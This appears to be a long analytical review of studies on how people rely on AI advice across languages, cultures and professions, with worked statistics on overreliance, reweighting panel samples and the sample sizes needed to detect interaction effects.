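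The factor from errors depends on the model. For the smaller version of Llama 3.1, it was 1.83 in Japanese, which brings the total ratio to 2.18. All these models date from 2024, so their error rates are out of date. If a newer model were wrong in 3% of its confident answers in both languages, the risk would be 2.0% in English and 2.4% in Japanese, and the ratio would fall to 1.19. Models' tendency to sound sure may last longer than these error rates. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models tend to sound decisive rather than express uncertainty.

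Even for GPT-4o, the factor of 1.32 is uncertain. The researchers asked the model to comment on its certainty and dropped answers that didn't follow the format. Only 29% of the English answers followed it, compared with 77% of the Japanese ones, so the two error rates come from differently selected answers. GPT-4o's overall error rate was 19% in English and 23% in Japanese, a factor of 1.20. Using that factor would lower the total ratio from 1.57 to 1.43. Translation may also have added errors, particularly in French and German. All the questions were machine-translated, but only the Japanese versions came from a set that people had checked.

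The formula covers only confident answers, and the models sounded sure more often in some languages than in others. The risk per answer would be

total risk = Σ share of answers with wording w × share of those that people use × share of those that are wrong

where w runs over confident, moderate and hedged wording. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's answers sounded sure, so people would act on a confident wrong answer in 0.42 × 7.5% = 3.1% of cases. In Japanese, at most 41% can have sounded sure, since 59% were hedges. At 41%, the figure would be 4.8%, but at 20% it would be 2.3%, lower than in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that people's disregard for Japanese hedges cancels out the benefit of having more of them. Their risk figures can't confirm this because they leave out the hedged answers.

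### What the game leaves out

The experiment didn't measure overreliance directly, because the AI's sentence stopped before the answer and nobody received wrong advice. The risk calculation assumes that people would be equally likely to use right and wrong answers with the same wording. That is plausible for the capital of Malawi, but people who see an answer about their own job or town will recognize some of the mistakes. The real rate of overreliance would then be lower than the calculated one. The difference would also vary between languages if people know more about the topics they read about in one language than in another.

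The rules may also have encouraged reliance. In Zhou and colleagues' original version of the game, participants gained points for using a right answer, lost points for using a wrong one and got nothing for looking it up, although people who look up an answer outside the game usually find it. The score also had no effect on participants' pay. These features probably affect the level of reliance more than they affect the difference between languages.

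The participants were also Japanese speakers who knew enough English to complete a questionnaire for an online panel, so they had learned what hedges mean in both languages. Someone who reads only Japanese might discount Japanese hedges even more. The experiment supports the claim that language can change a person's reliance, but results from 45 bilingual panel members can't show how much Japanese AI users in general rely on confident answers.

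### Email drafts in two styles

An AI's text can also fit or break local conventions of politeness. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked employed Prolific members in Japan and the United States to write three emails to a boss in their native language. In these emails, participants asked for last-minute leave, objected to a plan and turned down a project. They wrote the first without AI. For the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. Without AI, Japanese participants wrote more indirectly than Americans, so the indirect draft matched Japanese conventions and the direct one matched American conventions.

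The researchers measured reliance as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft.

| | Draft matching local conventions | Other draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants (86) | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| American participants (89) | 0.945 | 0.937 (difference not significant) |

For Japanese participants, the difference is three or four words in a 100-word email, which is small given how clearly people noticed the style. When asked which draft felt more natural, 49% of Japanese participants chose the matching one and 19% the other. Among Americans, 30% chose the matching draft, 22% chose the other, and 40% found both equally natural.

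Sakai and colleagues suggest that showing a boss too little deference is risky in Japan, while showing too much does an American little harm. They also note that Americans kept so much of both drafts that the amounts could not differ much. Translation is another possible reason. All three direct drafts came from English prompts and all three indirect ones from Japanese prompts, so the draft that broke local conventions was always a translation. Native speakers corrected unnatural phrases, but Japanese participants may have edited the direct draft partly because it still read like translated English.

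Participants kept most of the draft they received, so their style moved toward the draft's. With the direct draft, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer indirect or deferential phrases per 100 words than in the email they had written alone. With the indirect draft, Americans used 4.9 more. The emails were never sent, so the experiment can't show whether a boss would have minded, or therefore whether either draft was wrong advice.

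The averages also leave out people who didn't want the AI's help. Sakai and colleagues analyzed only participants who generated both drafts, which 96.6% of the Japanese but only 64.0% of the Americans did. Some of the other Americans said they wanted to express themselves in their own words or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. If we count emails written without a draft as 0, and assume that people who generated one draft kept as much of it as everyone else, the average falls to about 0.7 for the Americans and stays near 0.86 for the Japanese. So the Americans kept more of the drafts they generated, but the Japanese probably used more AI text overall. The Japanese were also more used to such tools, with 40% using AI for writing "very often", compared with 15% of the Americans.

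### Writing suggestions for Indian and American users

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) found that Indians relied more than Americans on AI suggestions that fit American culture better. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people rely more on text that fits their own culture. The study asked 118 Prolific members in India and the United States to write in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to ask a boss for leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. Its first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. AI text made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans', and Indians accepted 25% of suggestions, compared with 19% for Americans.

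The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of cultural fit, because other differences could have outweighed it. English is a second language for most Indians, and Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that non-native writers find suggestions more useful. They also cite evidence that people outside the West trust AI more.

Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, which the researchers take as a sign of poor fit. But they tested significance by treating 100 random resamples of the same essays as separate observations. Given how much the percentages varied between resamples, the 4-point gap is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

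Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, repeated the setup with 149 participants and showed some of them a summary of "the AI's values", taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. Across all conditions, AI text made up 44.0% of the Indians' essays and 17.7% of the Americans'. Among people who saw no summary, the figures were 51.0% and 21.9%. That Indian figure is close to the earlier 53%, but the American one is about half the earlier 42%, so the gap grew from 11 to 29 points even though the panel and model were the same. The second experiment had fewer tasks, slower suggestions and a recruitment notice asking for personal stories. Any of these could have changed how much Americans used the AI, so the gap between countries in one experiment is a poor estimate of the gap elsewhere.

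Showing participants the summary just after the opening questions about themselves lowered the AI's share of the text from 36.4% to 23.8%, averaged over both countries. Among participants who saw a summary, those whose values differed more from the AI's stated values also used less of its text. This fits the idea that people rely less on an AI they see as unlike them. But most of the suggestions were neutral on those values, so the summary changed how people saw the AI more than how well its text suited them. The analysis also didn't control for country, so the link between values and use of the AI's text could partly reflect the large difference between Indians and Americans.

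To separate the effect of cultural fit from that of country, researchers could give both Indian and American participants Indian-leaning and American-leaning suggestions, as Sakai and colleagues did with their two drafts. They could also let the Indian participants write in their first language.

Overreliance is harder to measure in writing than in a quiz, because most sentences have no correct version. An essay about the writer's favorite food is closer to a quiz, because the writer knows the true answer. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, none of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI named sushi as their favorite, but it appeared in three essays by the 36 who received AI suggestions. Three essays are too few to rule out chance, and some of those writers may like sushi best. Researchers could ask participants for their favorite food a few days before the essay, then count how often people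 let the AI replace that answer.

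## Professionals and lay people given the same advice

Doctors and recruiters receive AI advice on tasks they trained for, while lay participants often see a task for the first time. Testing whether this affects reliance requires giving both groups the same task and advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) did this in *Algorithm appreciation* with 301 lay people from Mechanical Turk and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave the advice less weight than the lay people did, whether they were told it came from humans or from an algorithm.

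### National security professionals and online workers

Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events. After each first answer, they saw advice and could revise their answer. Some read that an algorithm had produced the advice. The others saw the same number labeled as another person's estimate or, for the three events, as the average estimate of forecasters in a tournament.

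| Question | Advice | What happened | Advice's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the person in the photograph | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | – |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American or EU country impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyberespionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| Will the UK invoke Article 50, which starts its exit from the EU, before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

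The professionals' weight of advice stayed below 0.30, the typical value in advice-taking research. The two groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations. Lay people gave more weight to the algorithm than to humans, while the professionals heavily discounted both (p = .025 for the difference in pattern). In an earlier experiment with the same photograph and number, 202 lay people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from humans.

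For the photograph, ignoring the advice clearly makes estimates less accurate. Someone who first guesses 200 pounds ends up 19 pounds from the truth if they give the advice a weight of 0.45, and 29 pounds away if they give it a weight of 0.20.

The cost is harder to judge for the three events. Logg and colleagues scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

Brier score = 2 × (forecast − outcome)²

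where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The two groups were about equally accurate with advice labeled as human, but lay people were more accurate than professionals with advice labeled as algorithmic (p < .001). Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the algorithm.

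That conclusion depends on how three events turned out. The advice scored 0.68 on average, worse than the 0.50 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Following it helped on the Tesla question but hurt on the sanctions question for everyone whose initial estimate was above 12%. If Tesla had delivered about 3,800 more cars, the advice would have scored 1.28 on that question instead of 0.08, and ignoring it would probably have looked wise. The finding that professionals took less advice is more secure because it doesn't depend on these outcomes.

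The experiment also provides little evidence about overreliance, because none of the advice was clearly wrong. The sanctions advice came closest, but a 12% forecast isn't necessarily a mistake just because the event happened.

### Students and human-resources employees screening resumes

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments conducted in German with 1,403 people in total. The researchers deliberately included wrong advice.

 

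Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They checked 16 two-page resumes against a list of criteria and marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. Half the applicants met the criteria. A control group worked without advice, and the others saw a "prescreening" by either a colleague or an AI. The prescreening was right for 12 resumes and wrong for four. The first experiment tested 370 students, and the second repeated it with 242 human-resources employees.

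| Correct decisions | Students | Human-resources employees |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| With right advice | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| With wrong advice | 57.6% | 55.9% |

Across advice from the colleague and the AI, students followed wrong advice in 42.4% of decisions and employees in 44.1%. These figures are the rates of incorrect decisions after wrong advice, which equal the rates of following it because there were only two possible answers. For the AI alone, the regression coefficients imply that a typical participant in either group followed about 45% of wrong advice.

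The 1.7-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of at least 5 points. The employees could have overrelied slightly less than the students, but probably not much less.

These rates include mistakes that participants would have made without advice, and the control group makes it possible to estimate how many. If a is accuracy without advice and s is the share of otherwise correct decisions that wrong advice overturns, then

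wrong advice followed = (1 − a) + a × s

With a at 68.2%, s is about 16% for students and 18% for employees, assuming that wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer.

Cecil and colleagues write that participants followed incorrect advice in about a tenth of their decisions. That share is out of all 16 decisions, but only four came with incorrect advice, so it could mean that participants followed more than 40% of the incorrect advice.

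The employees may have done no better than the students because they were no more skilled at this task. They were 27 on average, with about three years in human resources, and half the students also had some experience in the field. Recruiters normally judge an applicant's overall profile, but here they had to apply strict rules that everyone had just read. The result suggests that working in a profession doesn't reduce overreliance unless it makes people better at the task, though it doesn't show what recruiters with 20 years of experience would do.

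### Explanations in the hiring task

The other three experiments tested whether explanations help people spot wrong advice. In two of them, a heatmap colored the words that the AI supposedly considered important. In the third, a bar for each criterion showed how well the applicant met it, so an "unsuitable" verdict with only green bars would indicate an error.

| Explanation | Correct decisions without it | Correct decisions with it | Change when the advice was wrong |
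|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per resume | 73.7% | 74.4% | +5 points |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.8% | 73.6% | −7 points |
| Bars | 72.6% | 74.3% | +2 points |

The last column is calculated from the regression coefficients. None of these differences is statistically significant, and those in the last column are not all in the same direction.

All three experiments used students, because the first two had found similar results for students and employees. The experiments therefore did not test whether professionals would make better use of explanations than students. Someone who has read thousands of resumes might notice more quickly that a heatmap highlights the wrong words.

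### Physicians and medical students diagnosing skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared groups with a larger difference in training. They asked 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs, with suggestions from an AI that was right on about 9.5 of them. Participants typed up to three diagnoses per photograph. Half gave a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion.

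The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and 21.5 points more often with it. Wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. But a physician who sees 2.5 wrong suggestions would, on average, have diagnosed only 0.3 of those cases correctly without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would also look resilient, because their accuracy would stay the same.

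Xu and colleagues use a different measure to compare physicians with medical students. They call participants "deferential" if those participants never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. In a regression covering both groups, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). People who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less, whatever their role.

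This measure doesn't distinguish following the AI from being bad at the task. Suppose somebody ignores the AI and is right on 11.5% of photographs. If the photographs that the AI gets wrong are no harder than the rest, this person has about a 74% chance of missing all of them and being counted as deferential. For somebody who is right 30% of the time, the chance is about 42%. Skilled people would therefore seem less deferential even if nobody took any advice. A better comparison would be how often each group adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, which researchers could count because the study recorded what participants typed.

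In the preprint's regression, physicians' deference did not fall steadily with experience. Compared with people who had one to three years of medical experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16 points less likely to be deferential, but those with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, which was not a significant difference. The preprint's regression tables for physicians also include an "under 18" age group, so at least one participant probably misreported their age or profession. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's article about the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, however, describes the physicians' resilience as scaling directly with clinical experience.

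The same project tested 623 lay people, whose accuracy fell by 21 points when the AI was wrong and a language model explained its answer. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, contrasts them with the clinicians who "caught AI errors". But the lay people had a different task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole. They got 70% right without AI, so their accuracy had much further to fall than the clinicians'. Xu and colleagues warn that the two tasks aren't directly comparable.

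### Experience in reading medical images

Two studies of medical imaging avoid the problem of very low accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
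|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They still did much better than their less experienced colleagues, but the groups averaged nine radiologists, so a few individuals could greatly affect the percentages. Without ratings made before the suggestions, it's also unclear whether the experienced radiologists resisted the AI more or would have made fewer mistakes on their own.

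*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compares each person's answers before and after AI feedback on X-rays. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and by 4.8 points among all participants, including students, so the other participants must have lost less than 4.8 points. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by about 13 points both among students and overall. The more experienced participants seem to have gained at least as much as students from right feedback and lost less from wrong feedback.

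Experts don't always benefit this much. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors looked for signs of disease in the esophagus. When the AI was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong first answer. Experts were also more likely to abandon a correct first answer that the AI agreed with. Both results have the same p-value (.042), so they may come from a single test. Experts also start with fewer mistakes, so the AI has less to correct.

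### Task skill, knowledge of AI and attitudes from work

Professionals can differ from lay people in their skill at the task, their knowledge of AI and the attitudes formed at work. Any of these differences could reduce overreliance, but they should have different effects on how people respond to correct advice.

Skill reduces agreement with wrong advice in two ways. Skilled people make fewer mistakes of their own, so fewer of their answers match wrong advice by coincidence. They can also check the advice against the evidence. A radiologist who sees a suspicious mass can reject a suggestion that the mammogram is normal without knowing anything about how the AI works.

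Knowledge of AI helps when it includes where a system tends to fail. A physician might know, for example, that a model was trained mostly on photographs of light skin, and double-check its suggestions for patients with dark skin. But the physician can't get the correct diagnosis from this knowledge, which may be why self-rated AI literacy had almost no relationship with appropriate reliance among the Florida computing students.

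People who are accountable for their decisions at work, or who have made them alone for years, may come to trust their own judgment more than any adviser's, whether the adviser is a person or an AI. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, when estimating verdicts, experienced lawyers gave advice less weight than law students did. This attitude protects people from wrong advice at the expense of missing some that is right.

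The table shows what to expect when advice contradicts a person's first answer.

| What the professional brings | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to check the advice against the evidence | Follows less | Follows as much or more |
| Knowledge of where the AI fails | Follows less when the error is typical | Follows about as much |
| General reluctance to take advice | Follows less | Follows less |

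The national security professionals fit the last row, since they discounted even the nearly perfect advice on the photograph's subject.

Knowledge of algorithms probably doesn't explain the gap, which remained after Logg and colleagues controlled for how sure people were that they knew what an algorithm is. Both groups gave similar ratings on that question (5.4 out of 7 for professionals and 5.0 for lay people). But the professionals were also older and almost all men, and they were competing for an iPad instead of $10, so their occupation may not explain the whole gap.

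Logg and colleagues expected the professionals to feel more expert than lay people on only two of the four questions, those about sanctions and Article 50. If the professionals discounted advice more on these two than on the photograph and Tesla questions, confidence in their own field would be a likely reason. If they discounted it equally on all four, a general habit would be more likely. The main statistical test combines the four questions, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

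The X-ray study fits the first row best. Non-students benefited from correct feedback and were harmed less by incorrect feedback, a pattern that general reluctance would not produce. They may also have known more about AI than the students, so skill isn't the only possible explanation.

In the hiring experiments, both groups were equally accurate without advice and followed wrong advice about equally often, as we would expect if task skill is what matters. Cecil and colleagues also controlled for AI knowledge, attitudes to AI and professional experience, and wrong advice remained just as harmful among the employees. These controls adjust for differences in overall accuracy, but they don't test whether people who know more about AI are less affected by wrong advice.

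Xu and colleagues included role, knowledge of skin disease and trust in the AI in the same statistical model, but had no measure of AI knowledge. Trust was not significantly related to being deferential, but participants rated their trust only after the task. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of West Point cadets with young adults also cannot isolate the effect of AI knowledge, because the cadets knew more about AI but were also better at recognizing aircraft and had military training.

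Researchers could separate the effects of skill and knowledge of AI by teaching them independently. They could randomly assign medical students to a course on skin conditions, a lesson on the AI's typical errors, both or neither, and then give everyone the same photographs and advice. Comparing the groups would show how much each kind of teaching changes reliance. Attitudes that take years to form can't be assigned, so researchers would have to measure them before the task in students and practicing physicians. They would also have to record a diagnosis for every photograph before showing the advice, and check whether the physicians also reject more of the correct advice than students with the same unaided accuracy.

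## What the studies share and how to carry an estimate to another population

The main studies of who relies on AI measured different outcomes, from attitudes to acceptance of wrong advice, so comparing their results requires care.

| Study | Participants | Characteristic compared | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,510 Prolific members, 1,099 census-matched members of other panels | Panel | Attitude | Prolific members saw less threat from AI and felt less moral concern for it |
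| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,016 adults in nine countries | AI background | Switching | Rose, then fell |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 young adults | Military training | Acceptance of wrong advice | Lower among cadets |
| Tully and colleagues | Students and online panel members | Tested AI literacy | Willingness to use AI | Lower with more literacy, but higher for less human tasks |
| Pitts and colleagues | 432 computing students | Self-rated AI literacy | Right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected | Almost no relationship |
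| Puppart and Aru | 36 Estonian high-school students | A short lesson on AI | Acceptance of wrong advice | No significant difference |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 545 Prolific members | Expected accuracy of the AI | Switching | Higher with higher expectations |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 351 people in OECD countries, 302 in India | Country | Attitude and share of advice followed | Trust differed, but behavior did not |
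| Schultze and Chen | 149 students in Germany, 142 in China | Country | Weight of advice | Higher in China |
| Rathi and colleagues | 135 bilingual Prolific members | Language of the AI's answer | Willingness to use an unseen answer | Higher in Japanese than in English |
| Logg and colleagues | 70 security professionals, 301 lay people | Profession | Weight of advice | Lower among professionals |
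| Cecil and colleagues | 242 human-resources employees, 370 students | Profession | Acceptance of wrong advice | About equal |

### Where the studies agree and disagree

Only four of these twelve studies (Kahn et al., Pitts et al., Cecil et al., and Puppart and Aru) reported how people responded to wrong advice. Two of the four suggest that skill at the task affects how often people follow wrong advice. The cadets were more accurate than the young adults and followed wrong advice less often, while the human-resources employees and the students were about equally accurate and followed it about equally often.

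Knowledge of AI made no clear difference in the three studies that measured or taught it, though each could have missed one.

Some of the contradictions arise because the studies measured different outcomes. Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI, while in the aircraft experiment, switching at first rose with AI background. Both can be true because someone can be eager to have AI write a poem and still reject its opinion on an aircraft. Similarly, OECD and Indian participants differed in how capable they considered the AI, but not in whether they followed it more than a human.

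The two results on professionals are harder to reconcile. The security professionals gave little weight to any advice, most of which wasn't clearly wrong, whereas Cecil and colleagues counted how many of the recruiters' decisions matched wrong advice. But a general reluctance to take advice should have lowered that count too, so recruiters may be less reluctant than security professionals.

Other contradictions come from how researchers measure AI literacy. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on a conversational assistant, although they trusted its competence less. The paper suggests that self-ratings may partly reflect confidence, which would help explain why the result differs from the one Tully and colleagues got with tests.

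*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, reports that novices tend to reject AI, that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust (trust that matches how good the system is), and that very frequent users may overrely. Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation is almost the opposite. They consider people in the middle the most likely to overrely, but their switch rates can't show whether this is true because they combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. The top groups also differ, since using AI very often isn't the same as knowing a lot about it.

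### Splitting the gap between two populations

A panel's average can differ from the target population's for two reasons. The panel may have a different mix of groups, or people in the same group may behave differently in the two populations. The formula separates these:

target average − panel average = Σ (p′ − p) × r + Σ p′ × (r′ − r)

- p is a group's share of the panel.
- p′ is the same group's share of the target population.
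- r is the rate at which panel members in that group rely on the AI.
- r′ is the rate at which members of that group in the target population do so.
- Σ means adding up the results for all groups.

The sum with (p′ − p) is the part of the gap due to different group shares, and the sum with (r′ − r) is the part due to different behavior within groups. Reweighting replaces p with p′ but keeps the panel's rates, so it removes only the first part.

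Suppose researchers group people by low, middle or high AI background. The shares are 15%, 50% and 35% in the panel, and 50%, 40% and 10% in the target population. These shares are invented, but the rates below come from Horowitz and Kahn's model of switching in nine countries.

| Rates for low, middle and high | Panel average | Reweighted average | Change before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background: 20%, 25%, 19% | 22.2% | 21.9% | −0.25 points |
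| Familiarity only: 19%, 29%, 22% | 25.1% | 23.3% | −1.75 points |
| AI background: 20%, 25%, 16% | 21.1% | 21.6% | +0.50 points |

In the first row, the low group's share rises by 35 points, which adds 0.35 × 20% = 7.0 points to the average. The middle group's share falls by 10 points, which subtracts 0.10 × 25% = 2.5 points, and the high group's share falls by 25 points, which subtracts 0.25 × 19% = 4.75 points. The average therefore falls by only 0.25 points, even though the two populations have very different AI backgrounds.

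The first and last rows differ only in the rate for the high group, which is 19% at the highest score any participant reached and 16% at the highest possible score. This difference reverses the sign of the change. The panel slightly overstates the target population's switching if the rate is 19% and slightly understates it if the rate is 16%.

All these rates are predictions for single points on a curve. A real middle group would include people on both sides of the peak, so its average would be below 25%.

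They are also switch rates, not overreliance rates. Estimating the target population's overreliance requires r to be the share of wrong advice that each group follows.

Before reweighting, researchers can work out how much it could change the average. Matching the target population here would mean shifting 35% of the panel's weight between groups, so the average can't change by more than 35% of the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of following wrong advice. With rates of 19% to 25%, the limit is 2.1 percentage points. If the rates ranged from 30% to 60%, it would be 10.5 points.

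### When reweighting works

*When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) lists reweighting as one way to apply the results of a study to a target population when its sample isn't representative. It gives the right answer under three conditions:

1. The sample includes people from every group in the target population.
2. Researchers have measured the characteristics that affect reliance, and know how common each group is in the target population.
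3. People in the same group behave alike, on average, whether or not they belong to the panel.

Even when every group is present, a small one makes the result imprecise. In a sample of 300 with the shares above, 45 people have a low AI background, and they determine half of the reweighted average. The loss of precision follows from the shares:

effective sample size = sample size / Σ (p′² / p)

The sum is 0.50² / 0.15 + 0.40² / 0.50 + 0.10² / 0.35, or about 2.0. If answers vary equally within each group, the reweighted average of 300 people is therefore only about as precise as an ordinary average of 150.

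The other two conditions are harder to check. The unexplained gap in attitudes between Prolific and the census-matched panel suggests that at least one can fail. The survey may not have measured some characteristics that matter, or Prolific members may differ from other people with the same characteristics. Reweighting might still work for reliance, but it isn't safe to assume so.

When the third condition fails, reweighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose people with a low AI background in the target population switch 30% of the time instead of the panel's 20%, while the other groups behave as in the first row of the table. The target population's true average is then 26.9%. The panel's unadjusted average of 22.2% is already too low, and reweighting lowers it to 21.9%. Group shares account for −0.25 points of the gap between the panel and the target population, and behavior accounts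 for 0.50 × 10 = 5 points.

Researchers can test whether behavior differs within groups by giving the same task to a smaller sample recruited directly from the target population. They can then compare r′, estimated from hospital staff, with r, estimated from panel members who have the same AI use and skill at the task. If the two differ, researchers should use the staff's own rates.

### Why an effect may carry over when a level doesn't

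There is good evidence that findings from online panels can hold for the public. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, reanalyzed 27 pairs of survey experiments. In each pair, the original study used a nationally representative sample, and the replication used the same protocol on Mechanical Turk. Earlier work had found similar average treatment effects in the two samples. Coppock and colleagues checked whether the effects were also similar within 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party.

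A group's effect in the original study differed significantly from its effect in the replication in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). No comparison showed significant effects in opposite directions. Of the 156 group effects that were significant in the originals, 118 were also significant in the replications on Mechanical Turk.

The groups that responded most strongly in an original experiment usually did not do so in its replication. Effects within each experiment were so similar across groups that the order of the groups was mostly noise, so this mismatch does not show a failure to replicate. Coppock and colleagues conclude that online samples give similar average effects mainly because most people respond to these treatments in much the same way.

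The samples weren't identical, however. Of 393 comparisons, 59 showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. Most of the groups were also small. *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a blog post responding to the study, argues that all treatment effects vary and that the useful question is by how much.

These findings concern treatment effects rather than levels of reliance. A treatment effect is the difference in reliance between people who receive a treatment, such as a warning about the AI's errors, and people who don't. Anything that changes both groups' reliance by the same amount cancels out. If Prolific members follow wrong advice 8 percentage points less often than the public, with or without the warning, a study on Prolific understates overreliance by 8 points but measures the warning's effect correctly. This holds even if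 nobody knows why Prolific members differ.

The same split applies to effects. Write d for the treatment's effect on a group in the panel and d′ for its effect on that group in the target population:

target effect − panel effect = Σ (p′ − p) × d + Σ p′ × (d′ − d)

If d is the same for every group, the part due to group shares is zero. With the shares from the earlier example and an effect of 10 points in every group, that part is 3.5 − 1.0 − 2.5 = 0.

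The estimate for another population also depends on whether the effect is constant in percentage points or in proportion. Suppose a warning lowers overreliance on a panel from 36% to 24%, and the public's overreliance without the warning is 48%. If the warning always lowers the rate by 12 points, the public's rate will fall to 36%. If it always lowers the rate by a third, the public's rate will fall to 32%. The panel's averages alone can't show which is right. The effect also can't stay constant in points when rates are very low. The cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice, so no treatment could lower their rate by 12 points.

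Coppock and colleagues studied mostly social and political attitudes, and none of their groups differed by AI literacy or experience with AI. In research on AI, several treatments do seem to affect people differently:

- **Describing the AI as well tested:** In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round right switched 20% of the time when they read that the AI was extensively tested and 16% when they read that it was still in testing. People with low practice scores switched about equally often either way. A more skilled sample would therefore show a larger effect.
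- **Disclosing the AI's accuracy:** If Bhattacharya and colleagues are right that disclosure works by correcting excessive expectations, it would do little in a population with lower expectations.
- **Explaining risks:** *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The messages brought the trust of people with low AI literacy closer to that of people with high AI literacy.

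The evidence on the risk messages is mixed. The researchers tested whether five participant characteristics changed the messages' effect on trust and on people's confidence in deciding when to trust the AI. Three of the ten interactions were significant, two of them involving AI literacy. After a common correction for ten tests, which lowers the threshold from .05 to .005, only the interaction with AI literacy for confidence remains significant (p = .001). Familiarity with AI, frequency of use and prior comfort with it did not significantly change the messages' effect, although panels differ from the public on characteristics like these.

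*The Online Laboratory* (2010) makes a comparison with medicine, where researchers feel fairly confident using a convenience sample to test whether a drug is toxic, but not how well it works. Similarly, an online panel can show that people sometimes follow obviously wrong advice, and often whether they do so more with one display than with another. It is much less suited to estimating how often hospital staff follow such advice.

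### How many participants it takes to compare effects

To find out whether an effect depends on AI literacy, researchers have to compare the treatment's effect in two groups. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why this takes so many people. Suppose half the participants have high AI literacy, half have low AI literacy, and half of each group receive the treatment. With N participants and a standard deviation of σ within each group, the standard errors are

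average effect: 2σ / √N

difference between the two groups' effects: 4σ / √N

The difference has twice the standard error because it combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the participants. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true value has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The required sample is therefore

N = (2.8 × 4σ / D)²

where D is the difference between the two effects. Suppose a warning lowers overreliance by 15 points among people with high AI literacy and by 5 points among people with low AI literacy, so D is 10. A standard deviation of 24 points is about what *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* found for overreliance. Then

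N = (2.8 × 4 × 24 / 10)² ≈ 720

The warning's average effect is also 10 points, but detecting it would take only about 180 people. If the two effects differed by 5 points instead of 10, the study would need about 2,900 people to detect the difference, 16 times as many as for the average effect. The blog post's title gives the same ratio, which is based on a difference half as large as the average effect.

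Studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had an average of 309 participants. With the same standard deviation and equal groups, a study of that size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between effects only if the difference were about 15 points or more.

Comparing two groups requires more people when one group is a small share of the sample. If only 15% of the sample has low AI literacy, detecting the 10-point difference takes about 1,420 people instead of 720. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting equal numbers from both groups, but they then have to reweight the overall average to match each group's share of the population.

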